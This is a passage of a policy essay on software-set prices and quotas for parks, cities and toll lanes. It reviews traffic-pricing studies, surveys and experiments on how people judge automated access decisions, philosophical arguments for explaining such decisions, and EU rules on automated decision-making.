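Learning systems need far more attempts than a city can give them. *End-to-end differentiable network traffic simulation with dynamic route choice* (2026) describes a different optimisation method, which took a computer a little over two hours to run through 10,000 rounds of simulating traffic and improving the tolls. A city has about 250 working mornings a year, so 10,000 attempts on real drivers would take 40 years, and drivers would suffer the bad ones. In simulation, the final tolls cut travel time by 54.5 percent compared with no toll, but that comparison doesn't show how much they would improve on a fixed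 toll.

Simulated results also depend on what researchers assume. *Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma* tests adaptive tolls on an invented city, with a built-in assumption that a toll cuts delays by 10 percent in residential areas and 15 percent in commercial ones. The study can show that its method recovers those effects, but not that real tolls have them. Its comparison with Singapore's road pricing gives a typical error of 12.3 minutes, which is more than the invented city's average delays of 5.5 to 8 minutes.

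None of these studies used a learning system to control a real road, and none describes one that sets entry prices or quotas for a park or city centre. Some operator may be using one without saying so. Washington's toll algorithm responds to traffic automatically, but the state's engineers decide how steeply it raises the price, as they did when the state changed its tolls in 2024.

### How drivers have received changing prices

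Washington's I-405 express lanes opened in 2015 with a maximum toll of $10. In January 2024 the state's transportation commission raised the maximum to $15 and the minimum from 75 cents to $1, according to its *Tolling changes for the I-405/SR 167 corridor adopted* (2024). Of the more than 5,000 emails the commission had received, 4,200 opposed the change, according to The Herald's *I-405 express lanes soon to become more expensive for commuters*. Speakers at the meeting worried about low-income commuters.

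We can't infer much from the emails about whether drivers mind a toll that changes every five minutes, because people who email a commission are rarely typical and these people were objecting to a higher price. Drivers made 9 million trips in the lanes in 2023, at an average toll of $2.41, and 70 percent of daily trips were free or cost less than $1. Anyone who dislikes the price can stay in the free lanes, so this use is weak evidence that people would accept the same pricing at the only entrance to a park.

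Some evidence suggests that poorer drivers gain too. *Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma* cites a 2025 study of I-405 by Cody Cook and Pearl Li, whose model suggests that lower-income drivers may benefit more than others because they have longer commutes.

News reports tend to focus on extreme cases. Potomac Local News' *Woman says I-66 express lanes cost her more than $100 round trip* (2026) describes one driver's complaint about a road in Virginia. An operator should expect its highest price to become its best known, even though a complaint like this doesn't show what people usually pay.

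Survey evidence on frequent price changes is scarce. The research Manville cites found that people are suspicious of them, which suggests that drivers may object to the changes themselves as well as to the price.

San Francisco adjusted its parking prices much more slowly, with weeks between changes. Its SFpark scheme, which began in 2011, raised a block's hourly rate by 25 cents if the spaces had been more than 80 percent full and lowered it if they had been less than 60 percent full. Average meter prices fell slightly during the pilot, and the city later extended the method to its other meters. That shows the scheme could survive politically, though not that drivers liked it. It probably helped that the steps were small and published, and that prices also went down. Fabusuyi and Hampshire estimate that their faster alternative, which predicts demand, performed about 16 percent better than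 SFpark's rules.

Singapore charges drivers as they pass under gantries, using a timetable that sets a price for each half hour. Armlovich explains in *How to Price Congestion*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, that the transport authority resets the timetable every quarter. It aims for speeds of 45 to 65 kilometres per hour on expressways and 20 to 30 on main city roads. Prices adjust to traffic over months, but a driver can still look up tomorrow's charge.

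Singapore has charged for road use since 1975, longer than any other city. But one party has governed Singapore throughout, so the scheme's survival is weaker evidence of public consent than Stockholm's referendum. A satellite-based replacement could let the authority charge by distance in real time, which would test whether drivers accept losing the timetable of charges.

### What real-time change is worth

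Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026), in *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, estimate how much a city loses by charging a fixed toll instead of the best possible changing one. They start with a bridge that can't carry everybody who wants to cross in the morning rush. Each person either drives or takes a train, whichever costs them less. The cost of driving has four parts:

cost = uncongested drive + waiting in the queue + penalty for being early or late + toll

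All these costs are in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes. People's preferred crossing times are spread evenly over the rush. The train costs the same however many people use it.

Suppose 6,000 people an hour want to cross a bridge for two hours, and the bridge carries 4,000 cars an hour. The train is $10 worse than an uncongested drive, counting fare, time and discomfort. Drivers would pay $20 to avoid an hour in the queue, $10 to avoid arriving an hour early, and $40 to avoid arriving an hour late. Nobody will pay a toll above $10, because the train would then be better. With a fixed $10 toll, 8,000 people drive without a queue, 4,000 take the train, and the toll raises $80,000.

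Under the paper's formulas, the toll that raises the most money starts at $6.67, climbs to $10 over 20 minutes, stays there for most of the rush, and falls back to $6.67 in the last five minutes. The lower toll at the start and end leads about 560 more people to drive, a little earlier or later than they wanted. Revenue rises to about $82,800. The fixed toll earns 97 percent as much because the two tolls are identical for most of the morning.

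Jalota and colleagues prove that the best fixed toll on such a bridge always earns at least half of the maximum revenue, and at least two thirds in many realistic cases. They also fit the bridge model to the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and a city-wide version to New York's toll zone. In the city version, too many cars reduce the number that get through each hour. The results depend on how unpleasant people find an hour on public transport compared with an hour of driving. The researchers consider a ratio of 1.5 to 5 realistic.

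| Best fixed toll compared with the best changing toll | Bay Bridge | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost, realistic range | up to 10% | up to 20% |
| Extra total cost to travellers, realistic range | up to 25% | up to 8% |
| When transit is far more unpleasant than that | about 15% less revenue; total cost can more than double | revenue loss can exceed 50% |

Total cost here includes time, inconvenience and the other costs of each trip, but not the toll, which transfers money from drivers to the city. By this measure, the toll is therefore equally good whether cleaners or bankers pay it.

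A fixed toll looks even better at today's prices. If people find transit time about 1.8 times as burdensome as driving time, the model's best fixed toll equals the actual $8.50 on the Bay Bridge and $9 in New York. That toll raises roughly 97 percent of the maximum revenue and adds less than 1 percent to total cost. But the researchers got the 1.8 figure by fitting the model to those tolls, not by measuring New Yorkers' preferences. If the true figure is 4, the loss from a fixed toll is larger.

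These comparisons overstate the benefit of real-time software. In the main model every morning is the same, so the city could publish the best changing toll in advance as a timetable. Most of the gap comes from charging more at 8:30 than at 6:30, which a timetable can do without AI. The paper cites an older result that a toll with three steps removes three quarters of the queuing that a continuously changing toll would remove, although that result assumes everybody wants to arrive at the same time.

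Software that reacts to live data is most useful when something unpredictable happens, such as a crash. The researchers' model accounts for such events by letting demand and bridge capacity vary at random. A fixed toll set in advance still earns, on average, at least half as much as a toll tailored to each day. That is a worst-case guarantee, so real-time pricing could still earn much more than a fixed toll where conditions are erratic.

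A fixed price could work worse at a park or beach than on a bridge that commuters cross every day, because a sunny weekend can bring several times as many visitors as a rainy one. But other differences make real-time prices less useful in parks. Many park visitors come once and decide weeks ahead, so they can't learn the prices and change their plans the next day as commuters can. Cars leave a bridge within minutes, but park visitors stay for hours, so a higher price at noon does nothing about the people already inside. The model also doesn't account for trampled plants or a spoiled view.

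The most important difference is the train, which limits what any operator can charge, so across the realistic range the fixed toll that raises the most money on the Bay Bridge is also the best one for travellers. When the alternative gets much worse, the two tolls differ, and the revenue-seeking toll rises as people become more desperate. The reassuring result for New York is therefore little reason to trust a revenue-seeking system at a place with no substitute.

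### Limits on the software, and what they cost

A legislature or agency can let software change prices while limiting how far and how fast they change, and for whom. The park example shows how some common limits work. The table uses the same crowd in each case, although lower prices would attract more people.

| Limit | Price at 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00 | Family of four arriving at noon |
|---|---|---|
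| None | €9, €11, €10 | €44 |
| Cap of €10 | €9, €10, €9 | €40 |
| No change larger than €1 an hour | €6, €7, €6 | €28 |
| One hour's notice of every change | €5, €9, €11 | €36 |

**Caps.** A price cap lets people know the most they could pay. Armlovich, who wanted New York to change its toll every few minutes, proposed a $20 maximum in each direction because drivers would otherwise be anxious about the price. In the traffic model he used, reaching a target speed of 10 miles per hour in the evening peak required a toll of about $23, and the cap reduced the speed to 9.9. A cap close to the toll required for the target speed therefore slows traffic very little.

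A cap well below the price needed to keep traffic moving does more harm than one close to it. WSDOT's *Take a look under the hood* (2024) argues for the higher maximum toll because tolls had been reaching the old one more often, and speeds fell when they did. Buses and carpools use the lanes free, so a limit meant to protect paying drivers can also slow down bus riders and carpoolers. The state also has a legal goal of keeping average speeds above 45 miles per hour for 90 percent of peak hours, according to the Washington State Transportation Commission's *I-405 & SR 167 Express Toll Lanes Rates & Policies*.

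Raising a price cap also affects people who pay less than the maximum. Officials stressed that drivers paid the maximum on only about 4 percent of I-405 trips. But The Columbian's *Seattle area express tolls soon to go as high as $15* reports that engineers also planned to make the toll climb faster above $7. Roy Jennings, the only commissioner to vote against the change, objected that people paying $9 to $12 would pay more than before.

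A price cap must also cover the whole trip. Washington plans to connect its toll lanes in summer 2027 and charge by segment. KIRO 7's *Get ready, drivers* (2026) puts the possible cost of driving the full corridor at $54, which would be a bad surprise for a driver who remembers the $15 maximum.

Limiting how much the price can change at once protects people already on their way, but it leaves the price lagging behind demand. On a road this delay can hurt everyone, because fewer cars get through once traffic breaks down. Crowding doesn't stop a beach or park from working in the same way, so slow price changes do less harm there. The limit need only apply to increases, so software that may raise the price by €1 an hour could still cut it by €4 when the site empties.

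Announcing prices in advance lets people choose before they set out, but in the example it makes the price highest at 13:00, when the site is emptiest. Armlovich suggests that drivers might accept price changes every 15 or 30 minutes more readily than constant changes, because they would have time to pick another bridge or delay the trip. That notice would be too short to help a family two hours away.

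Honouring the price they saw protects them better. The family books at 10:00, pays €5 each, and keeps that price if it arrives by 13:00, while people who book later pay more. Visitors can then get the lower price by booking a few hours ahead, rather than the ten days that Venice will require. The operator loses some control over the crowd, because it can't raise the price for people who have already booked. Similarly, software may raise a quota when a forecast turns out too cautious, but it should not cancel places that people already hold.

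**No personal prices.** A personal price is based on the software's estimate of what a particular individual would pay. A published group discount, such as New York's reduced toll for drivers on low incomes, is different because people can look it up and challenge it. On the busy day in the earlier example, a single price of €18 leaves the 1,000 people who get in better off by €5,000 in total. Software that knew the most each person would pay could admit the same people and take that €5,000 too.

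However, on the quiet day, a revenue-seeking operator with one price turns away half the people who want to come, while with personal prices it would admit all of them, including the poorest, because even €1 from someone adds to its revenue. But a public operator could fill its park that day by making entry free, without knowing anything about its visitors.

Tolls can also work well without personal data. Stanford HAI's *Counting Cars* (2023) describes an earlier method by Jalota and other researchers that adjusts tolls using only the number of cars on each road. In tests on models of real road networks, it beat several traditional methods without knowing where drivers were going or how much they valued their time. A ban on personal prices would still leave this method available.

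The ban also has to cover close substitutes for personal data. Kadem and colleagues simulated a ride service that sets fares by where people start and finish, and they assigned travellers to income groups by the average income of their starting area. A fare based on someone's home area can therefore act as a fare based on their income, even if the software doesn't use names.

The general argument against all these limits is that they don't remove the shortage. If 1,200 people are on site, the target is 1,000 and the price has reached its cap, either the site stays too crowded or staff close the gate and a queue forms. Some drivers with an urgent reason to travel would rather pay $25 than pay $15 and sit in traffic. Armlovich describes this as a choice between knowing the price and knowing the travel time, and a plumber with appointments to keep may prefer to know the travel time. An operator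 that sets a cap should say which rule will apply once the price reaches it.

Armlovich's proposal describes the changing toll as a discount from a known maximum, which could soften the conflict. A park could announce €10 as its summer price and let the software only reduce it. The family in the example would set out expecting to pay €40, and would either pay that at noon or save €4 by arriving at 11:00. The prices are the same as under the €10 cap, but Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found that people judge a price by the terms they expected. A family that planned for €40 would have no reason to complain that the park broke a promise.

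## How people judge access decisions made by a machine

A family turned away from a park may mind more or less depending on whether a ranger or a computer made the decision. Researchers have tested such differences for about a decade, mostly with short invented cases in online surveys. Starke and colleagues reviewed 58 of these studies in 2022 and found that the results varied with the context. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of more recent economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) finds neither a general dislike of algorithms nor a general liking for them.

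The experiments below that come closest to rationing access to public places are about school tutors, daycare places, transplant livers and parking fines. None of the experiments tests entry to a park, a city centre or a toll road, or a price that software changes during the day.

### Software against the methods it would replace

Most of these experiments compare software with a human decision-maker, but parks rarely let a ranger pick visitors one by one. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, made a more useful comparison. In November 2021 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,378 US parents about a school district that could not afford a tutor for every pupil who had fallen behind. The district was thinking of switching to a model that predicts which pupils will have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent read about one method the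 district currently used and said whether that method or the model was fairer.

Overall, 63 percent chose the model. It beat a weighted lottery by 81 percent to 19, a simple rule based on income and test scores by 61 to 39, parents' requests by 56 to 44, and school counsellors' judgement by 54 to 46. Parents who rejected the lottery wrote that it could give a tutor to a child who didn't need one.

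The lottery result probably doesn't carry over to trail permits. Pupils differ widely in how much they need a tutor, and lotteries tend to look bad when need varies. People who want to hike the same trail on the same Saturday have more similar needs, so a model would have little to predict. The result is more relevant to the cooled garden in a heatwave, where some people's health depends on getting in.

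Parents disagreed most about methods that rely on personal knowledge of a child. Among those with a college degree, 70 percent thought the model fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 percent of those with no more than a high-school education. Sixty-two percent of liberals preferred the model to requests, compared with 32 percent of conservatives. Johnson and Zhang had expected less-educated parents to distrust requests, because earlier research shows that schools respond more to pushy, well-off families, but these parents thought that a mother or a counsellor knows things about a child that aren't in a database. Some visitors may feel the same way when a national website replaces a local ranger in handing out permits.

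### Adding a person to the decision

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied how much of a decision an official handed over to software. The 1,598 participants, all US online workers, read about school admissions, the placing of refugees in towns, and police searches in areas with a high predicted risk of violence. Each person saw the same procedure in all three cases and rated its fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), without learning what the procedure had decided.

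| Who decides | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| An official who sees the software's analysis and always does their own | 5.20 |
| An official alone | 4.89 |
| An official who usually relies on the software | 4.84 |
| Software alone, with no override | 4.64 |

The software scored 0.25 points below the official, a small difference given that ratings varied by about 1.5 points from person to person. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about the official would give the higher rating only about 55 times in 100. After adjusting for other traits, Republicans rated every procedure about 0.6 points higher than Democrats did, which is more than the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated procedures.

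An official who mostly follows the software scored almost as well as one who does all the work, and the difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. An agency could therefore win most of the available approval by keeping an official who rarely checks anything, but this would do much less for its justified legitimacy.

People like combining an official with software partly because they expect more accurate decisions. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for how accurate people thought each procedure was, the advantage of the careful official with software over the official alone fell from 0.25 points to 0.11. The penalty for software alone fell only from 0.25 to 0.21, so people disliked something besides its expected mistakes. The experiment doesn't show what that was, because the software-only procedure was also the only one in which nobody could overrule the result. If people mainly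 missed the override, a gate attendant with the power to let someone in would fix much of the problem.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, asked 572 people about decisions made by EU politicians, by AI, or by the two together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, and AI that supported politicians as more legitimate than AI alone. Waldman and Martin (2022) found that human oversight raised the perceived legitimacy of software used in public decisions, especially important ones such as those about parole and health care.

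A more recent experiment suggests that a sense of control is part of what people miss when a machine decides. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gave groups of people different descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some read only about officials, some read about AI and its benefits, and some read about AI, its benefits and one risk, such as the state coming to depend on the software or people being unable to contest its decisions fully. Reading about efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control, and reading about the risks lowered both. An agency that advertises shorter queues could therefore gain approval while its visitors feel less in control, and a survey that asked only about approval would miss that loss.

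### Winning, losing and the size of the stakes

Winners of the Brazilian housing lottery approved of it far more than losers did, and people judge algorithms in the same way. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) asked online workers to judge an algorithm that decides who gets a qualification that opens up more jobs. People rated it fairer when the decision went in their favour, and this raised their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was biased against some groups lowered them.

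People's opinion of a decision doesn't depend only on whether it went their way, though. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people who all faced policy decisions that went against their stated wishes. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences of the issues, and an interactive display showed them next to the predicted support for each policy. Using the display increased people's trust, their understanding of others' views and how legitimate they thought the decision was. The AI didn't make the decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that people accept a machine ruling against them, but it suggests that a refused visitor might accept a limit more readily after hearing from someone whose street or campsite had been spoiled by crowds.

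Studies conflict on whether people prefer software more or less when the stakes are high. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise a 2020 study by Araujo and colleagues in which people rated software and officials as about equally fair overall, but favoured software when the consequences were severe. They preferred it more for bringing criminal charges than for issuing a parking fine. Waldman and Martin found that people most wanted a human involved in serious cases.

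Nagtegaal (2021) found a different dividing line among public employees, who thought software fairer for simple tasks that are easy to put into numbers and a person fairer for complex ones. This doesn't resolve the conflict, since deciding whether to prosecute someone is both complex and serious. The distinction may still be the best guide for a park. Counting cars and closing a gate at 600 visitors is very simple, while predicting who would gain most from a visit is complex.

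### Reasons, published rules and published code

The most detailed evidence on explanations comes from *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), which surveyed 4,250 people, representative of German adults up to the age of 69 by age, gender and education. Its three cases are all refusals. A local government turns down a woman who applied for a place for her three-year-old at three bilingual daycare centres near her home, a master's programme rejects a student, and an Afghan asylum seeker is refused a move to a centre near his sister.

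Half the participants saw a refusal that an official had signed. The other half saw one that described itself as fully automated. The refusals also gave different reasons:

- no reason;
- a bare statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations;
- the general criteria, which for daycare were the centres' capacity, closeness to home and the date wanted;
- the criteria plus the specific cause, which was that the centres Ms L. named had no free place;
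- the criteria plus what would have changed the result, which was that she might have got an offer from centres further away.

Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower each refusal scored than an official's refusal without reasons, across all three cases and after adjusting for differences between participants.

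| Reason given | Official | Software | Software's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Specific cause | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |

Whether a refusal gave a specific reason affected how fair people thought it was more than whether software or an official made the decision. People rated an automated refusal that named the cause 0.64 points fairer than an official's refusal that explained nothing. Specific reasons also helped software more than officials, cutting the fairness gap between them by about two thirds. The gap almost closed in the university case, and it fell from 0.63 points to 0.26 in the daycare case, which is the closest to rationing access to a public place.

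The line about "applicable regulations" gives the applicant no information, but it raised an official's rating by 0.40 points. In the university case, people thought an official who wrote only this line was fairer than one who listed the actual criteria, and as fair as one who gave a specific reason. Software's ratings fell further below the official's when the software used the line. People apparently trust that an official followed the rules, so the line can also help an official who didn't.

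Ms L. might also resent hearing that she should have asked for centres further away. In the daycare case, people rated a plain statement of the cause 0.4 points higher than an explanation of what would have changed the result. Visitors to a park may respond better to "all 600 places for Saturday have gone" than to "you would have got in on Thursday", though the second is more useful to someone who still wants to come.

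The researchers wrote these reasons themselves, and the software was imaginary. A short, true reason is possible when a system uses a head count or a lottery, but may not be when a learning system sets a price from thousands of inputs. The finding therefore supports explaining decisions only where the system can be explained. Longer explanations may not solve the problem, since Henning and Langenbach cite research in which long or complicated ones reduced trust in automated decisions.

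Explaining a decision doesn't always make it seem fairer. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment with a platform like Spliddit, a website that calculates fair ways to divide things such as rent or chores. Letting people change the division made it seem fairer, but explaining it did not. A group of 4,000 strangers can't renegotiate 600 places the way a small group can renegotiate chores, but letting a visitor swap a Saturday for a Tuesday would give back a little of that control.

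Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that explaining an algorithm's decision raised trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection. The study tested both in the Netherlands, using a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and the effects were not consistent across the two cases. But in a 2024 Portuguese survey summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), openness and strict rules mattered most to whether people trusted public bodies' use of AI. People may want someone to be able to check the system without wanting to read it themselves. If so, an agency should publish its code for the few people who can find faults in it, but shouldn't expect this to make visitors like the system more.

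### When people prefer the machine

The usual argument for software is that it doesn't play favorites, act on moods or take bribes. One parent in the tutoring survey wrote that the algorithm "doesn't care who the student is, what color they are". Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe two earlier studies in which this kind of thinking affected the results. In one, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a traffic officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local police had too few Black officers. In the other, students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly, and with less bias, than a committee.

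The preference for machine decisions extends to serious matters. Participants in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* appeared to support using AI for that purpose. Impartiality isn't always the reason for the preference. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, analysed a large set of consumer surveys and found that people often chose an algorithm over a person, especially when it offered an added benefit such as a lower cost.

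*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people, in which an unfavourable decision seemed fairer when it came from AI than from a human, because people saw AI as unemotional. This seems to contradict the German result, in which every applicant lost and software still scored worse. Two differences between the studies might explain this. Choi and Chao's participants judged decisions about themselves, made by organisations that were not necessarily public, while the German participants judged how a public authority had treated a stranger. If the first difference explains the results, people turned away by software may mind it less than voters who read about them. Nobody has tested this for a park, so an operator that assumed it would be taking a risk.

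None of these experiments involves corruption. Software should look best where clerks are known to sell permits, but it prevents bribery only if nobody can pay to have the data or settings changed. People who distrust the clerks may also distrust the software that the clerks' bosses bought. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that trust in AI depends partly on trust in the institution using it.

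Evidence of bias weakens the preference. Choi and Chao found that reminding people of AI's potential biases reduced its advantage. In the story Johnson and Zhang gave parents, the district noticed a year after the switch that the model wrongly rated children who had changed schools often as having little need, because it lacked their old grades. Many of these children came from poorer families, and the model never recommended a tutor for them. After reading this, 43 percent of parents still wanted the district to use the model, whereas 63 percent had first called it fairer.

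The drop is hard to interpret exactly, because the question had changed from which method was fairer to which the district should use. The update also described a fault in the model but none in the alternatives, which would make any method look worse. Of the parents who had first called the model fairer, 37 percent now opposed it, although the paper's introduction says most did. Opposition was 10 points higher among those with no more than a high-school education than among college graduates, and 8 points higher among those with incomes under $30,000 than among those above $100,000. The people least likely to suffer from the fault were the most willing to accept it, so even genuine majority support can be a poor defence of a biased system.

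*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public bodies as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They blamed a public body more if it had built the algorithm itself than if an outside firm had. This gives operators a bad incentive, because they could reduce the blame they face by buying a system they understand less well.

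### From a survey answer to behaviour at the gate

People's answers about invented cases can predict their real choices under good conditions. Hannan and colleagues cite a test by Hainmueller and co-authors, who compared survey answers with votes in Swiss towns that used to decide by referendum which foreigners could become citizens. The best survey design asked people to choose between two applicants described side by side, and its results came within 2 percentage points of the real votes on average. This supports using surveys to study who people think deserves a place. It offers less support for the experiments in this section, because most of them ask people to rate a single story, a design that did worse in the Swiss test. The Swiss voters were also judging strangers on paper, much as survey respondents do, so the test doesn't show how well surveys predict the reactions of people who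 are themselves refused entry, such as a parent who has driven two hours to a closed gate.

In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 people used a public-service kiosk for tasks with different stakes, the lowest being an ID renewal, with the work divided between official and AI in different ways. People probably react more naturally to a kiosk than to a written description of one. But a study of 43 people is likely to miss a difference as small as the quarter of a point that separated officials from software in the American ratings.

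Researchers often justify measuring perceived fairness by saying that people obey authorities they think are fair. This link may be weak at a toll or a ticket gate. Many New Yorkers who opposed the congestion toll paid it anyway, because otherwise they would have been fined or had to take the train. Disapproval of an automated gate would more likely show up in complaints, lawsuits and elections, though the people turned away may not be able to vote in those elections.

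Opinion can also change after launch. Attitudes to Gothenburg's road charge improved after it began, largely because people came to prefer what they already had. A survey experiment measures a first reaction, so it may understate how well people would accept software after a year of use. The tutoring survey gives some reason to expect acceptance, since most parents preferred the model even though the story presented it as a change from the existing method.

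People learn less from living with software than from living with a toll. A driver sees the traffic and the bill every day, but a rejected applicant sees one rejection and can't tell whether the system is working well for everybody else. A fault like the one in the tutoring story can go unnoticed for a year and then come out all at once. Support for an automated system could therefore grow through habit and then collapse in a week, and we can't predict that from the toll polls.

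A park could test whether human review changes visitors' judgments with a modest field experiment. It would keep the same quota and software all season, and on randomly chosen days a ranger would review the software's number before it took effect. Signs and refusal messages would truthfully tell people which kind of day it was. To reliably detect a difference of 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, the park would need about 600 answers for each kind of day, and more if visitors on the same day tend to answer alike. At least half of the answers should come from people the park refused.

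## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and keeping officials answerable

Giving a specific reason makes an automated refusal seem fairer, but an operator may owe people reasons even if they would be just as content without them. Suppose software turns a family away from a park because it is full, and neither the family nor anyone else can find out how the software decided. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters when the decision was correct.

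### Why a correct refusal may still need a reason

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as one-way control. The park can change how the family spends its Saturday, but the family has no similar control over the park. Lazar holds that anyone with this kind of power must use it for a good purpose, use it in the right way, and have a right to it. Preventing overcrowding is a good purpose. But the fact that the park is full doesn't prove that staff followed an existing rule, or that anyone with authority approved the rule. Lazar argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find these things out, because people don't have an equal relationship with officials if they can't tell whether those officials treat them as equals.

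On this view the park owes its explanation mainly to the political community, and the family has a claim largely as members of it. A family that the park rightly turned away may have no grievance of its own, but the citizens in whose name the park acts can still object to a secret procedure. The park doesn't need to give every visitor a detailed explanation, but it must be able to explain a decision when someone asks. Where each decision matters little but there are many of them, as when a park turns away 100,000 people a year, Lazar thinks explaining the whole system is more urgent.

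Lazar's argument works less well for outsiders such as Venice's day visitors, who never authorised anyone to charge them a fee. The argument does cover people whose freedom a system restricts, but a visitor's strongest reasons for wanting an explanation are practical ones, namely to spot a mistake in their own case and to plan a better trip next time.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher sets a higher standard, arguing that coercive public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. "Algocracy" is Danaher's word for government through algorithms that shape and limit what people can do. Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses where software assigns each product to whichever shelf has room. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks a general knowledge of a public system's purpose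 is not enough, and that citizens must be able to examine the factors the system uses.

A park that explained only that its software keeps the crowd below 1,000 would fail both tests. It could pass Lazar's by also publishing its rules, the data it uses and the name of whoever approved them, because Lazar doesn't ask anyone to explain how a neural network works internally. Danaher doubts that people can get the understanding they need, since companies guard their methods and each algorithm depends on others. But Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should stop using algorithms, because algorithms can produce better results than officials and may be less biased.

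### When accuracy or a fair draw is enough

One reply to both philosophers is that results matter more than reasons. Most patients, for example, would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that the same argument would excuse a wise dictator. He adds that medicine is a special case because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing.

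Accuracy can substitute for reasons when software estimates the size of a park's crowd, but not when it chooses who gets in. Anyone can count the crowd to check that it stayed below 1,000, so it does little harm if nobody can explain the software's forecast of arrivals. But no trial can show that the software admitted the right 1,000 people, because people disagree about whether those are the keenest, the neediest or a random selection. The operator's interests also diverge from the visitors' if it keeps the money from higher prices.

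Lotteries pose a stronger challenge to the duty to give reasons. A draw is fair because there is no reason why one applicant won and another lost. "You lost a fair draw" is a complete explanation, provided that the loser can check that a fair draw took place. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to fine people for littering and keeps no record. The next day none of them can prove that they have any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

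The same problem could affect a permit draw. If 4,000 people apply for 1,000 places, each has a 25 percent chance. If the manager first gives places to 50 friends among the applicants, everyone else's chance falls to about 24 percent, and no loser could detect that from their own result. To prevent this, the operator can publish a coded list of applicants and its shuffling method so that anyone can repeat the draw. It can then start the shuffle from a number it can't control, such as the result of a national lottery held after entries close.

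### What moving rules take away

Lazar's standards for using power properly include clear rules that people know in advance and that officials apply consistently. A system that keeps learning can break all of these standards. For example, it might charge €6 at 9:00 with 1,100 people on site, update itself, and charge €8 at 9:10 with the same number on site. A family that learned the 9:00 rule can't use it to plan. If they think the software made a mistake, they can't prove it, because the rule they would need to show it no longer exists.

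The family at 9:10 may also have paid the extra €2 because the system was experimenting, a reason the operator would rather not give. A learning system has to try different prices to see how people respond, but this is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike. An operator could reduce the problem by experimenting only in simulation, or by trying only lower prices on real visitors.

A fixed, published formula avoids most of these problems. For other systems, it helps to separate three things that an operator might explain.

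| What the operator explains | Example | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | "You paid €9 because 1,400 people were inside at 11:00" | Spot a mistake in their own case |
| The current rule | "The price changes each hour by one cent for every person above or below 1,000, up to €10" | Plan a visit and check any price |
| The objective | "Keep the site at or below 1,000 people, whatever this does to revenue" | Argue that the park should aim for something else |

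Explaining individual decisions can fail to reveal that the rule behind them is bad. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent debt notices to people it calculated had been overpaid benefits. Lazar recounts how a class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a method it should not have used. A recipient could see that one figure was wrong, but learning the rule applied to everyone showed that the whole scheme was unsound.

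A learning system may have no rule that anyone can write down, but the operator can still explain a single decision by experiment. It can rerun the 9:10 version of the software with 1,000 people on site instead of 1,100 and compare the prices. This works only if the operator saved that version. The system's objective is always available because engineers had to write it. The operator should publish it as it appears in the code, since "managing congestion" could describe a program that is rewarded for revenue.

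Operators often argue that disclosing how a system works helps people cheat. This argument is weak for crowd pricing, because people who use the rules to their advantage come at a quieter hour, as the operator wants. It is stronger for a priority score, because applicants who know what earns points may misreport their circumstances. Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary and suggests explaining secret systems to elected representatives in private.

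### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions that EU or national law allows. Under the first two, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. A law that creates the third exception must include its own safeguards.

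The EU's Court of Justice read this restriction broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it protects people even if they have never invoked it.

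If a park ranks applicants with software bought from a supplier and its staff admit whoever scores highest, a court could treat the supplier's score as the decision, even though a ranger signs the permits. The operator would then need one of the three exceptions. It could still argue that losing a day in a park is not a "similarly significant" effect, and no ruling has settled the question.

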